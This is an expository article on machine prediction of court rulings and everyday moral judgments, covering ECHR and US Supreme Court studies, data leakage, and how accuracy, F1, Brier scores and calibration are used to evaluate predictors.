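# Machine prediction of court decisions and community moral judgments

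## How machines predict verdicts and how the predictions are scored

Verdict prediction uses a computer program to guess, from a description of a case, how an authority will judge it. The authority may be a court applying law or a crowd of ordinary people saying whether somebody behaved badly. The legal branch is older. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, traces computational studies of judges' votes back to the 1940s, and Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from a period of about ten years on predicting court decisions. Large collections of everyday moral judgments date only from around 2020.

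Arthur Hutchinson, a prisoner serving a whole life sentence for murder in England, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that a sentence with no prospect of release was inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. In February 2015 the Court found no violation. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) included the case in their data for *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. They split each published judgment into its sections, removed the one that announces the outcome, and used the rest as the input text. They recorded the outcome as +1 for a violation and −1 for no violation, so Hutchinson's case was labeled −1. Researchers score a system by comparing its predictions with these recorded outcomes, which are called verdict labels.

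On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe conflicts from their own lives and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. One poster had opened the door to an insurance salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor could speak, and closed it again. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters sided with the poster. The story is one of about 32,000 that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected from the forum in *Scruples*. Its input text is the title and body of the post, and its verdict label is "other", meaning that the other party (here the salesperson) was in the wrong.

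### From labelled cases to a predictor

Most of these systems learn by supervised training. The program receives many labeled inputs, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as well as they can. The program then predicts labels for new, unlabeled inputs.

To build their program, Aletras and colleagues counted how often the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases occurred in each case, and grouped words that turn up in similar cases into 30 topics. Training then gave each topic a weight. In the Article 3 cases, a topic containing "prison", "food" and "overcrowding" got +11.70, which pushes towards "violation", while a topic containing "sentence", "life", "imprisonment" and "release" got −17.40. To classify a case, the program multiplies the amount of each topic in the text by that topic's weight and adds up the results. It predicts "violation"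 if the total is positive and "no violation" if it is negative, without applying the text of Article 3 as a rule. A judgment that often discusses the length of a prison sentence, as Hutchinson's does, therefore leans towards "no violation".

A program can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so researchers test it on cases they have held back. Lourie and colleagues trained on 27,766 stories and held back 2,500 for development and another 2,500 for testing. Aletras and colleagues had only a few hundred cases, so they used cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

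Leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the predictor through its input or training data, makes it hard to hold cases back properly. People on the Reddit forum sometimes edit their stories after reading the verdicts, so Lourie and colleagues used the original wording, which a bot on the forum preserves, and dropped any story for which they couldn't find it. Stiglitz objects to splitting court cases at random into training and test sets. Cases from the same year share a political climate and the mood of the judges, so training on half of a year's rulings gives a program information about the other half. He trained his own model on the Supreme Court's 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term.

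The word "prediction" can also mislead lawyers, who expect it to mean a statement about the future. Medvedeva and McBride point out that machine learning researchers use it for any classification of an unseen case, even if a court decided that case years ago.

A general language model can predict a verdict from a pasted description of the case, without special training. This worked badly in 2021, when Jiang, Hwang and colleagues reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the general model GPT-3 was 60.2 per cent accurate, against 92.8 per cent for Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. That gap is a poor guide to current models. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which prompted general models got between 76 and 82 per cent of the Supreme Court's 2023 cases right. His own trained model got 82 per cent in the 2024 term, but because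 the terms differ, the two results don't settle which approach is better. Prompting also makes leakage harder to rule out. A general model is trained on a large part of the internet, possibly including news reports of the ruling it is supposed to predict, so a fair test needs rulings that came out after the model's training data ends.

### Where the labels come from

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all its cases come from individuals, who must first have tried every effective remedy in their own country's courts. Most applications end without a judgment. In 2025, the Court declared inadmissible or struck out 31,562 applications and decided 7,011 by judgment, according to its *Statistics 2025*. One judgment can decide many applications. The Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human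 Rights publishes its annual report* (2026) states that the Court delivered 914 judgments in 2025, of which 816 (89 per cent) found at least one violation. Since a single judgment may find a violation of one article and none of another, researchers usually choose one article and label each case as a "violation" or "no violation" of it.

The US Supreme Court mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts, and it chooses which ones. In its 2024 term it received 3,856 filings and heard argument in 73 cases, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). The full bench has nine justices, and each justice casts a vote. Researchers label a vote "reverse" if it goes against the lower court's decision and "affirm" if it upholds it, and they label the outcome of the whole case the same way. Reversals are more common. Stiglitz explains that the justices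 seldom take up a decision they think is correct, so they disproportionately hear cases they suspect the lower court got wrong.

Many of the labels come from the Supreme Court Database, which offers one file with a row for each dispute and another with a row for each justice in each dispute. The CORGIS Dataset Project, which repackages the data, includes a variable for whether the party that brought the case won. With both files, a system can be scored on vote-level accuracy, the share of justices' votes it predicts correctly, and on case-level accuracy, the share of final outcomes it predicts correctly. The two scores can differ widely. If a system predicts that all nine justices will reverse and they reverse by five votes to four, it has the case right but four votes wrong. If it predicts a five-to-four reversal and one of those five justices votes to affirm instead, it has eight votes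 right but the case wrong.

Moral verdicts have no official record, so researchers pay people for them or collect them from places where people give them for free. Lourie and colleagues did both. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the less ethical of two actions. Five workers judged each pair. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the library remark was worse.

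They took the stories' labels from the forum, where commenters vote with abbreviations. A program searched the comments for these abbreviations and sorted the votes into five classes, and the class with the most votes became the story's label. In the development set, 54.4 per cent of votes blamed the other party, 29.8 per cent blamed the author, 8.9 per cent blamed nobody, 4.8 per cent blamed everybody, and the rest asked for more information. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) instead merges the verdicts into two classes, according to whether the author is at fault, so a story in which everyone behaved badly gets the same label as one in which only the author did.

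### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted label matches the recorded one. An accuracy figure means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy a system would get by always giving the most common label, without reading anything. For the 2024 term of the US Supreme Court, Stiglitz calculates that always answering "reverse" gets 65 per cent of votes and 73 per cent of cases right. On the Strasbourg figures for 2025, always answering "at least one violation" would be right about 89 per cent of the time.

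Accuracy can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. In an invented set of 100 cases, 77 are violations and 23 are not. A predictor that always answers "violation" scores 77 per cent but identifies none of the non-violations. A second predictor, which uses the text of each case, correctly labels 57 of the violations and 18 of the non-violations, for a score of 75 per cent. Its accuracy is lower, although it is the only one of the two that can tell the cases apart.

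Precision and recall bring the difference out, and both apply to one label at a time. Precision is the share of the system's "non-violation" answers that are correct. The second predictor gives that answer 38 times (18 times rightly, and 20 times about cases that were really violations), so its precision is 18/38, or 0.47. Recall is the share of the real non-violations that the system finds, here 18/23, or 0.78. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

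F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A system can't get a good F1 for "non-violation" by giving that answer in every case, or by giving it once and being right. Researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the plain average, which gives rare and common labels equal weight.

| | Always "violation" | Second predictor |
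|---|---|---|
| Violations found, of 77 | 77 | 57 |
| Non-violations found, of 23 | 0 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| F1 for "violation" | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| F1 for "non-violation" | 0 | 0.59 |
| Average F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 50% | 76% |

The same thing happens with real data. Always answering "reverse" is correct for 65 per cent of votes and 73 per cent of cases, but Stiglitz reports an average F1 of only 0.40 for votes and 0.42 for cases. F1 can also be used to check the labels. Lourie and colleagues compared the verdicts their program extracted from forum comments with verdicts they read off by hand, and the average F1 was 0.92, so a few of the labels treated as correct in such a dataset are wrong.

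The last row of the table shows another remedy, balancing the test set. The balanced set contains all 23 non-violations and 23 of the violations, drawn at random. The predictor that always predicts "violation" now gets 23 of 46 right, or 50 per cent. The second predictor should still identify 18 of the non-violations and about 17 of the violations, or 76 per cent of the cases. Aletras and colleagues balanced their data this way, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations for each article, so the baseline for their results is 50 per cent.

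A balanced score measures how well a system separates the two kinds of case, but it can be a poor guide to how often the system would be right about the cases a court decides. If 89 per cent of cases were violations and the second predictor recognised each kind as reliably as before, it would be right about 74 per cent of the time, some 15 points below the first predictor, which reads nothing. The first predictor would then be the better choice for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, but it would be useless for finding the rare application that will fail.

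Many systems also give a probability with their answer, and two further measures assess it. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A system that gives a violation a 90 per cent probability scores 0.01 on that case if the court finds one and 0.81 if it doesn't.

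Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Events given a 70 per cent probability should happen about 70 per cent of the time. To measure calibration, Stiglitz sorts predictions into ten bins by probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the justices voted to reverse, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. The result is called the expected calibration error.

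A system can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. In the invented example, a system that gave all 100 cases a 77 per cent chance of violation would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be about 0.18, better than the 0.23 of a system that predicted violation with complete certainty every time. The choice of baseline therefore affects how large a model's advantage looks in published comparisons. Stiglitz compares his model's Brier score of 0.17 on justices' votes with the 0.35 of a system that is always certain of reversal. A system that gave every vote a 65 per cent chance of reversal would score about 0.23, a much tougher standard. His model still beats that score, but by about a quarter rather than about half.

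These measures all compare a system's output with a record of what a court or crowd decided. Normative competence is the ability to judge, for relevant reasons, what a norm requires in new cases, and to correct mistakes about it. Compliance is acting as a norm requires when one could act otherwise. If a system did well on every measure, for Hutchinson's case, the salesperson's and thousands more, what would its accuracy show about its normative competence, and would it show anything about its compliance?

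## Forecasting a ruling versus classifying a written judgment: the European Court of Human Rights

Accuracy shows little about a system's competence with norms unless we know what the system read before it answered. A program that searches a judgment for the words "there has been a violation" will match nearly every verdict label without assessing anything. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) therefore divides the research into three tasks, which differ in the information the program is given.

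Outcome identification means extracting a ruling from a judgment that already states it. In *Automatically identifying eviction cases and outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021) worked on finding the eviction cases among published Dutch judgments and recording how they ended. This can save a researcher from reading thousands of judgments.

Outcome-based categorisation means sorting published judgments by outcome, using text that was written after the outcome was known but has the outcome removed. COHUBICOL's *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, an entry in the research project's catalogue of legal technology, describes an example from 2017. Sulea and colleagues trained a program on the full text of French Supreme Court rulings. They masked the label the program was supposed to predict, but the court had written the rest of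 each text knowing how the case had ended.

Outcome forecasting uses only material that existed before the ruling. *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* (Medvedeva, 2022) presents JURI Says, a website that forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights using information available many years before the verdict.

A program is forecasting a ruling if it reads only text that existed before the ruling, so it can forecast one from ten years ago. A program that reads the facts section of a judgment is categorising, even if the judgment was issued yesterday.

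### The 2016 experiment

Aletras and colleagues hoped that a program could forecast which applications were likely to succeed, so that the Court could deal with them sooner. But they had no access to the applications or the parties' briefs, so they used published judgments as a stand-in. By the definitions above, their experiment is outcome-based categorisation.

The dataset contained 584 judgments in English: 250 on Article 3 (torture and inhuman or degrading treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life, home and correspondence). It was balanced between violations and non-violations, so the baseline accuracy is 50 per cent.

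Aletras and colleagues used a support vector machine, a program that here adds up weighted features (the frequencies of topics or of sequences of one to four words). Training sets the weights to leave as wide a gap as possible between the violations and the non-violations. When they trained the program separately on different parts of the judgments, the "Circumstances" section, which describes the events behind the complaint, predicted the outcome best.

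| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences from "Circumstances" | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Both together | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

Later writers usually quote the 79 per cent in the last row. Predictions from "The Law", the section that contains the legal arguments, averaged only 62 per cent. Aletras and colleagues read this contrast as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts and much less to legal rules. The rival theory, legal formalism, holds that judges decide cases by applying rules to facts.

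The contrast is weak evidence for either theory, because most of the cases had no "Law" section, and a program can't learn much about legal reasoning from documents that don't contain any. The section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases (162 under Article 3, 52 under Article 6 and 146 under Article 8). Aletras and colleagues explain that this happens when the Court finds a case inadmissible, which they count as a non-violation. That can't explain all the missing sections, because the balanced set of 250 Article 3 cases contains only 125 non-violations. At least 37 of the 162 Article 3 cases without the section must therefore have been violations, unless the counts come from a larger set than the one used for training.

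Some of the program's correct answers also had little to do with the right in question. In several Article 3 cases, such as *Buldan v. Turkey* (2004), somebody had died and the main complaint was about the right to life under Article 2. In such cases the Court concentrates on Article 2 and rarely examines Article 3 separately, so the label for Article 3 is "no violation". The program got these cases right, but the label reflects how the Court organises its judgments. A person who knew only what Article 3 forbids might well have given the other answer.

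### Which cases get a judgment

A program trained on judgments learns only from cases that reached judgment. Aletras and colleagues give figures for 2015. The Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits, which decide whether the state violated a right. Single judges rejected or struck out some 78,700 applications, committees about 4,100 and chambers 900. A judgment can cover several applications, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but rejections still far outnumber judgments. The Court doesn't report most of the rejected cases, so they provide no text to train on.

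For someone deciding whether to apply, the most likely result is rejection at the first stage, often for a reason such as missing the deadline or not having tried the domestic courts. Judgments include almost no such cases, so a program trained on them would label even a hopeless application "violation" or "no violation", by comparing it with cases that got much further.

Lawyers and economists have long argued that the cases which reach a final ruling are unusual, because people drop or settle the clear ones. Aletras and colleagues accept that this selection could explain their result. If most applications with a clear answer under the rules end early, the remaining judgments will be those where the rules leave room for doubt, and the facts will seem to matter more than they do in law generally. They therefore warn against applying the finding to domestic courts, which hear a much wider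 range of cases.

The inadmissible cases that did get into the data may also have inflated accuracy. If many of the "no violation" labels belong to decisions rejecting an application and many of the "violation" labels to full judgments, a program can score well partly by telling the two types of document apart. How much this helped in 2016 is unknown.

### More articles, later cases and judges' surnames

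Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling, of the University of Groningen, published a larger version of the experiment in 2020. They downloaded the English judgments available in September 2017 and trained a separate support vector machine for each of nine articles of the Convention, using equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They removed the "Law" section because the Court's reasoning there sometimes refers back to the violation it has just found. They thought that leaving it in had inflated the scores Aletras and colleagues reported.

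Their programs averaged 75 per cent accuracy. On the three articles from the 2016 experiment, they averaged 77 per cent with 1,942 cases, compared with 79 per cent for Aletras and colleagues with 584. Removing the legal reasoning therefore made little difference to the score, as one would expect, since using "Circumstances" alone had already given 76 per cent. The criticism of the "Law" section is fair, but that section doesn't account for most of the 2016 result.

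Testing on cases later than the training cases made a bigger difference. In the main experiment, the training and test cases were mixed at random from the same years. The Groningen team then trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014–2015 and from 2016–2017. They also trained on cases up to 2005 and tested on cases from 2016–2017. Average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, and was lower when the gap between the training and test cases was longer.

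The drop in the 2014–2017 tests comes mainly from the passage of time, rather than from having fewer training cases. When the team mixed the years again but cut the training set to the size used in those tests, the score stayed close to 77 per cent. The test with the ten-year gap is harder to interpret because it left only 112 training cases for Article 3. Both the law and the disputes change over time. Article 8 protects correspondence, for example, and people corresponded very differently forty years ago. A person who understands why the Convention protects letters has some idea of how it applies to email, but a program that relies on word frequencies needs new examples.

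In another experiment, the team gave the program only the surnames of the judges who heard each case, instead of the text, marking each of 185 judges as present or absent. The program's average accuracy was 65 per cent. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, it correctly classified 79 per cent of the cases in a test set that contained only violations.

The result doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the judges in the chamber influence the decision to a large extent. The judge elected for the accused state always sits in the chamber, and each state has only one judge at a time, so the surnames are clues to which country is accused and roughly when. If a country has overcrowded prisons and the Court receives hundreds of complaints about them, the surname of that country's judge will correlate with violations whatever the judge thinks. The data also record only the chamber's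 decision. The Polish judge Lech Garlicki sat in 44 of the Article 13 cases used for training, and the chamber found no violation in 38 of them, but these figures don't show how he voted.

The surname test is more useful as a warning that accuracy doesn't show a program is applying the Convention. The program had no information about what anyone had done to the applicant, but its accuracy was within ten percentage points of that of the programs given the facts.

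Even the tests on later cases were classification rather than forecasting, because the programs read text written after the rulings, as Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*.

### Facts written after the hearing

The Court writes the "Circumstances" section after hearing the case, so it may not be a neutral starting point. Suppose a prisoner complains that guards beat him, and the government replies that he fell. If the judges believe the prisoner, they may describe the blows, name the guards and note that the medical report is missing. If they don't, they may mention some bruises and the date a doctor examined them. Both accounts can be accurate and leave out the result, yet a program that counts words could learn to tell them apart. Deleting the final ruling doesn't remove this leakage.

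Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might fit its account of the facts to the outcome it prefers. They gave three reasons for still treating that account as a reasonable, if crude, proxy for the parties' submissions. The Court has limited powers to find facts, so it mostly relies on what domestic courts have established. It can't openly show bias, so it has to write neutrally and is unlikely to leave out a crucial event. And the two sides seldom dispute the facts as the Court presents them; they argue instead about whether those facts amount to a violation.

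These are good reasons to think that the facts sections are honest, but weaker reasons to think that they don't leak the outcome. Even when the Court takes every fact from a domestic judgment, it still chooses which ones to repeat and how much space to give them. A neutral tone doesn't prevent this either, since a program can use any word that appears more often in violation cases, however dry. Nor does the parties' agreement rule it out, because both sides can accept every sentence of a summary that would have contained different sentences had the case gone the other way.

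The defence works better for this court than for most. Medvedeva and McBride point out that facts usually emerge during litigation. Each side refines its story in reply to the other, witnesses change their accounts, and in the lower courts the judge generally has to decide whom to believe. By the time a case reaches Strasbourg, much of that has already happened in the national courts.

In 2020, the Groningen team offered its own defence of using the facts section of a judgment to forecast the ruling. When the Court notifies a government of a complaint, it sends a statement of the facts, often years before the judgment. The team argued that these facts remain unchanged in the final text.

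Aletras and colleagues wrote that their method should also work on applications if the published facts are similar enough to the original applications. Some later readers have dropped this condition. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, a 2024 article, gives the 79 per cent figure and describes a system that compares a newly uploaded petition with earlier cases. In the 2016 experiment, however, both the training cases and the test cases were published judgments.

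### Forecasting from pending applications

The condition can be tested because the statement of facts that the Court sends to a government is public. Lawyers call a case at this stage a communicated case, and roughly 15 to 20 per cent of applications get this far. The statement summarises the applicant's story and puts questions to the government. In *Arki v. Hungary*, for instance, the Court asked in 2014 whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

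Medvedeva and colleagues matched these documents with the rulings that followed. They labeled a case "violation" if the Court found a violation of at least one article, and counted applications rejected as inadmissible on their merits as non-violations. They trained two versions of each program on the same cases, one using the facts section of the final judgment and the other using the communicated document. They tested both versions on cases decided in a later year than any in the training data.

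The three programs tested were a support vector machine and two programs based on BERT, a language model that represents words in their context. LEGAL-BERT had been trained on legal texts, and H-BERT processes the facts of a case one at a time and then combines them. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three programs, next to the majority baseline calculated from the number of cases with each label.

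| Year of ruling | Always "violation" | Reading the judgment's facts | Reading the communicated document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 78–87% | 66–68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 79–92% | 61–67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 56–62% | 60–65% |

On the same 2019 cases with the same labels, H-BERT was 92 per cent accurate with the judgments and 65 per cent accurate with the communicated documents, so the difference must come from the texts. This gap undermines both defences of the facts section. The published facts differ too much from the earlier documents for accuracy on one to be used as a measure of accuracy on the other.

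In 2018 and 2019 the best forecasts beat the baseline by eight or nine points. The programs' average F1 scores over the three years were between 0.57 and 0.67, while always answering "violation" would get about 0.4, so they could distinguish violations from non-violations to some extent. H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, the more advanced programs, were usually well ahead of the support vector machine at classifying written judgments but no better than it at forecasting. A researcher who tested the programs only on judgments would have concluded that the newer technology had made rulings much more predictable.

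In 2020, unlike in earlier years, reading the judgments gave the programs no advantage, and every program did worse than always answering "violation". Medvedeva and colleagues looked for an explanation in changes to the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the countries involved and the Court's policies, but found none. They treat the year as an anomaly, which is reasonable because the results for 2016 and 2017 follow the same pattern as those for 2018 and 2019. Still, an unexplained drop in performance is a concern for a system meant to work on future cases.

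Medvedeva and colleagues tested whether their support vector machine scored higher on judgments because the facts in them were longer, at about 2,000 words on average against 1,800 in the communicated documents. They cut the judgments' facts to the length of the communicated documents and ran the program again, and its average F1 for 2019 rose from 0.79 to 0.83. They concluded that the extra length wasn't responsible for the gap, and that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. The program's hundred most heavily weighted features are consistent with this leakage. They averaged 2.5 words in the judgments and 1.4 in the communicated documents, perhaps because the Court uses stock phrases when it writes up a decision.

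A communicated document also gives only the applicant's side, while the final judgment draws on the government's reply and the Court's own investigation as well. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from missing evidence rather than from removing leakage, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The programs forecast violations better than non-violations, as one might expect if they were given only the complaints. The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs a forecast, since neither the government's future reply nor the Court's later wording is available when the forecast has to be made.

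Communicated cases are also a selected group, because the Court has already looked at each application and decided to pursue it. The document doesn't exist until then, so an applicant can't use such a program before applying. Once the document exists, a forecast might help with deciding whether to settle.

### How many studies forecast anything

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers to find out how common this problem was. The papers were in English, were published between 2014 and August 2023, and reported experiments on predicting court decisions. The survey excluded work on other legal bodies, such as the panels that decide disputes over internet domain names. For each paper, Medvedeva and McBride read the description of the data and checked whether the test input would have been available before the judgment. They accepted training on judgments as long as the test input met this condition.

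Only 12 papers (7 per cent) passed, and 7 of them used text as input. Three more might have passed, but their data were private. One of these three, on construction disputes, used the value of the claim as a feature. If that was the sum the claimant asked for, it was available before the ruling, but if it was the sum the court decided on, it revealed part of the outcome.

Leakage can also come from the user, who may have to decide part of a case before the system can predict the rest. Collenette and colleagues' decision tree for the right to a fair trial reaches a conclusion from the user's answers to a series of questions. Medvedeva and McBride excluded it because only a judge can settle some of those questions with authority.

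The 7 per cent figure depends on what the papers disclose about their data, and the survey may have missed some papers. Because the figure counts papers, a dataset used in many of them has a large effect on it. At least 27 of the papers were about the European Court of Human Rights, and 78 were about China. The scores in the other 93 per cent of papers can't be read as success rates for predicting what a court will do, though categorising judgments can still help researchers find patterns in a court's case law.

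One paper on the European Court of Human Rights reported 98 per cent accuracy using facts taken from judgments, while the 12 papers with suitable data reported between 56 and 79 per cent across nine courts. Among those 12, the only text-based work to exceed 70 per cent was an early version of the Groningen work on communicated cases.

Appeals are one of the few areas where text suitable for forecasting is easy to find, because the lower court's ruling exists before the higher court decides. Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, used such rulings from Brazil's federal courts, which handle almost all their cases electronically. Their program scored 0.37 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They reported that it still did better than human experts, so the modest score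 may reflect the difficulty of forecasting as much as the quality of the program.

High scores can hide other weaknesses. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) criticises earlier work for concentrating on positive outcomes, where the court accepts that a right was breached. In the paper's tests, a simple BERT model predicting both positive and negative outcomes got an F1 of 0.75 for the positive ones and only about 0.10 for the negative ones. A lawyer deciding whether to take a case would need to know about both.

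### Has practice improved?

By 2026 researchers were discussing leakage openly, but most of them still didn't have the documents that would let them avoid it.

The Chinese datasets also take their input from written judgments. The best known, CAIL2018, contains more than two million criminal cases and uses the facts section of each judgment as input. A typical task is to name the charge. Suppose the facts section states that the defendant secretly took a phone from a passenger's bag. A program that answers "theft" has correctly labeled facts the court already established, but the main question at trial may have been whether the defendant took the phone at all. Medvedeva and McBride consider CAIL2018 and similar benchmarks of little or no help in predicting future judgments, however many cases they contain.

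Newer work has begun to address this. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 paper by Liu, Tong and colleagues whose title describes legal fact prediction as "the missing piece" in judgment prediction. The idea is that a forecaster must first work out which facts the court will accept. They also cite a 2026 dataset of civil appeals. But work on classifying criminal cases continues, including a 2025 system for defendants who face several charges.

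Watson and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of leakage, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes such as unfair dismissal. A claim could end in a win, a loss or some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the judgment after being told to leave out the outcome. Legal experts still found signs of the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter.

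The best program, which used 5,000 three-word phrases, had an average F1 of 0.623. Watson and colleagues used a language model to pick out 200 of those phrases that seemed to give the result away, such as "claimant failed to". A program trained only on those 200 phrases scored 0.561. That was higher than the score of about 0.51 for law PhD students specialising in employment law, who read the same summaries and claim descriptions as the original programs.

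When Watson and colleagues instead removed the 200 phrases and retrained the program on the rest, it scored 0.616, almost as high as before. They take this to suggest that judgments contain real predictive information as well as shortcuts, and that researchers can keep using the judgments if they check for leakage.

That conclusion is too optimistic. Cleaning removes only the phrases on a list, and people don't agree on which phrases belong there. In a check on 30 phrases, a law professor and a PhD candidate agreed on 73 per cent, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53 per cent. Some giveaway phrases probably survived. Removing phrases also can't undo the selection of facts. If the tribunal left out an event because it made no difference to the result, that event is still missing from the cleaned text. The experiment shows that the program didn't need those 200 phrases,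 not that it could have predicted the results from the original claim forms. Watson and colleagues say that claim forms would be the better input, but researchers can rarely get them.

Large language models haven't changed the form of the task much. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* covers 24 evaluations of judgment prediction. In 23 of them, the model had to choose a label, typically one of two, such as guilty or not guilty. Only six included a reasoning task.

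Better designs are possible where court files are accessible. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a model makes a new forecast each time a document is filed in a lawsuit. It estimates the probability of each of three outcomes, using only what a litigant could have known at the time, so the forecasts show how a case's prospects change as it proceeds. The researchers exclude the filing that records the result and everything else filed on or after that date, and they split the training and test cases chronologically. They keep earlier rulings in the same lawsuit, because a lawyer would know about them too. Few courts release enough of their files for this, but the US Supreme Court publishes most of the documents filed in its cases, and experts have coded its decisions in detail for decades.

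## Predicting how particular judges vote: the US Supreme Court

Records of Supreme Court decisions show how each justice voted, so a program can learn the habits of each justice as well as those of the Court. The same nine justices hear almost every case, and most stay for decades. A forecaster who knows how a justice voted in fifty earlier appeals by criminal defendants has a fair idea of how that justice will vote in the next one, and may need to know very little about the law in dispute.

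Predictors have become far more elaborate since 2002, but it is less clear how much better they do than always guessing "reverse".

### Six facts about a case

For the term that began in October 2002, the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and the legal academics Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim set up a contest between a statistical model and a group of lawyers. Epstein (2004) explains in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions* that the model rested on a common view in political science that judges' decisions depend largely on politics and the facts of the case.

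The model used six pieces of information: the appeals court the case came from, the area of law, the type of party bringing the case (an employer, for example), the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the party bringing the case made a constitutional claim. The team used past votes to build decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions. In an invented tree for a conservative justice, the first question might be whether the lower court's decision was liberal. If so, the prediction is "reverse". If not, the next question might be whether the case is about criminal procedure. Each path through the questions ends in the vote this justice usually cast in past cases with the same answers.

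The team compared the model's forecasts with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Each expert forecast only cases in their own field, before oral argument, the public hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyer. According to Stiglitz's summary, the model got 75 per cent of the cases right, the experts' individual forecasts were right 59 per cent of the time, and the experts' majority view on each case was right 66 per cent of the time.

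On individual votes, however, the two sides were about equally accurate, at 67 to 68 per cent. The experts probably made more of their mistakes on the pivotal votes in close cases. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, identifies such mistakes as the way a good vote predictor can still get the outcome wrong.

The model had an unusually favourable term to predict, so its result does not show that six crude facts about a dispute are generally more useful for prediction than a legal education. The same nine justices had sat together since 1994, one of the longest periods without a change in the Court's history, so the team had a large supply of past votes from the justices it wanted to predict. Stiglitz reran a simplified version on the 2024 term, training it on votes since 2010. It got 72 per cent of cases right, one percentage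 point less than always predicting "reverse" would have. When he kept closer to the original design and trained only on the current nine justices, who had sat together for just two terms, it got 70 per cent.

### Two centuries of votes

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, wanted a model that would keep working when the Court's membership changed. They started from the Supreme Court Database's entry for each vote, which covers the justice, the parties, the lower court, the month of argument and the issue (one of 384). They turned every category into a set of yes-or-no columns, producing 1,501 columns for each of about 250,000 votes.

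They also added summaries of each justice's record up to that term: how often the justice had voted to reverse, how often they had dissented, and how liberal or conservative their votes had been on average. One column measures the distance between the justice's usual political direction and that of the lower court's ruling, so a liberal ruling reviewed by a very conservative justice gets a large value.

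Katz and colleagues used a random forest, a program that grows many decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their predictions. A single tree picks up quirks of the cases it grew from, and averaging cancels some of these errors. The researchers predicted each term using only votes from earlier terms, then added that term's real votes to the data and grew five more trees. They grew a new forest when a justice left or joined. Over nearly two hundred terms, from 1816 to 2015, they predicted 71.9 per cent of votes and 70.2 per cent of case outcomes correctly.

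Always predicting "reverse" is a poor baseline over such a long period. The Court reversed in only about 40 per cent of the cases in the data, although it did so in 63 per cent of those from the last 35 terms. Katz and colleagues therefore compared the forest with a rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. That rule got 66.2 per cent of votes and 67.5 per cent of cases right. They chose ten terms because that length worked almost best in hindsight, which gave the rule an unfair advantage, and the forest still beat it. With 28,000 cases, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the forest's margin at the case level was less than three percentage points, even with 1,501 columns of data.

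The forest also did worse relative to the simple rules after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. Katz and colleagues suggest that his Court may be less predictable than earlier ones. Always predicting "reverse" may also have become harder to beat because the Court now reverses so often.

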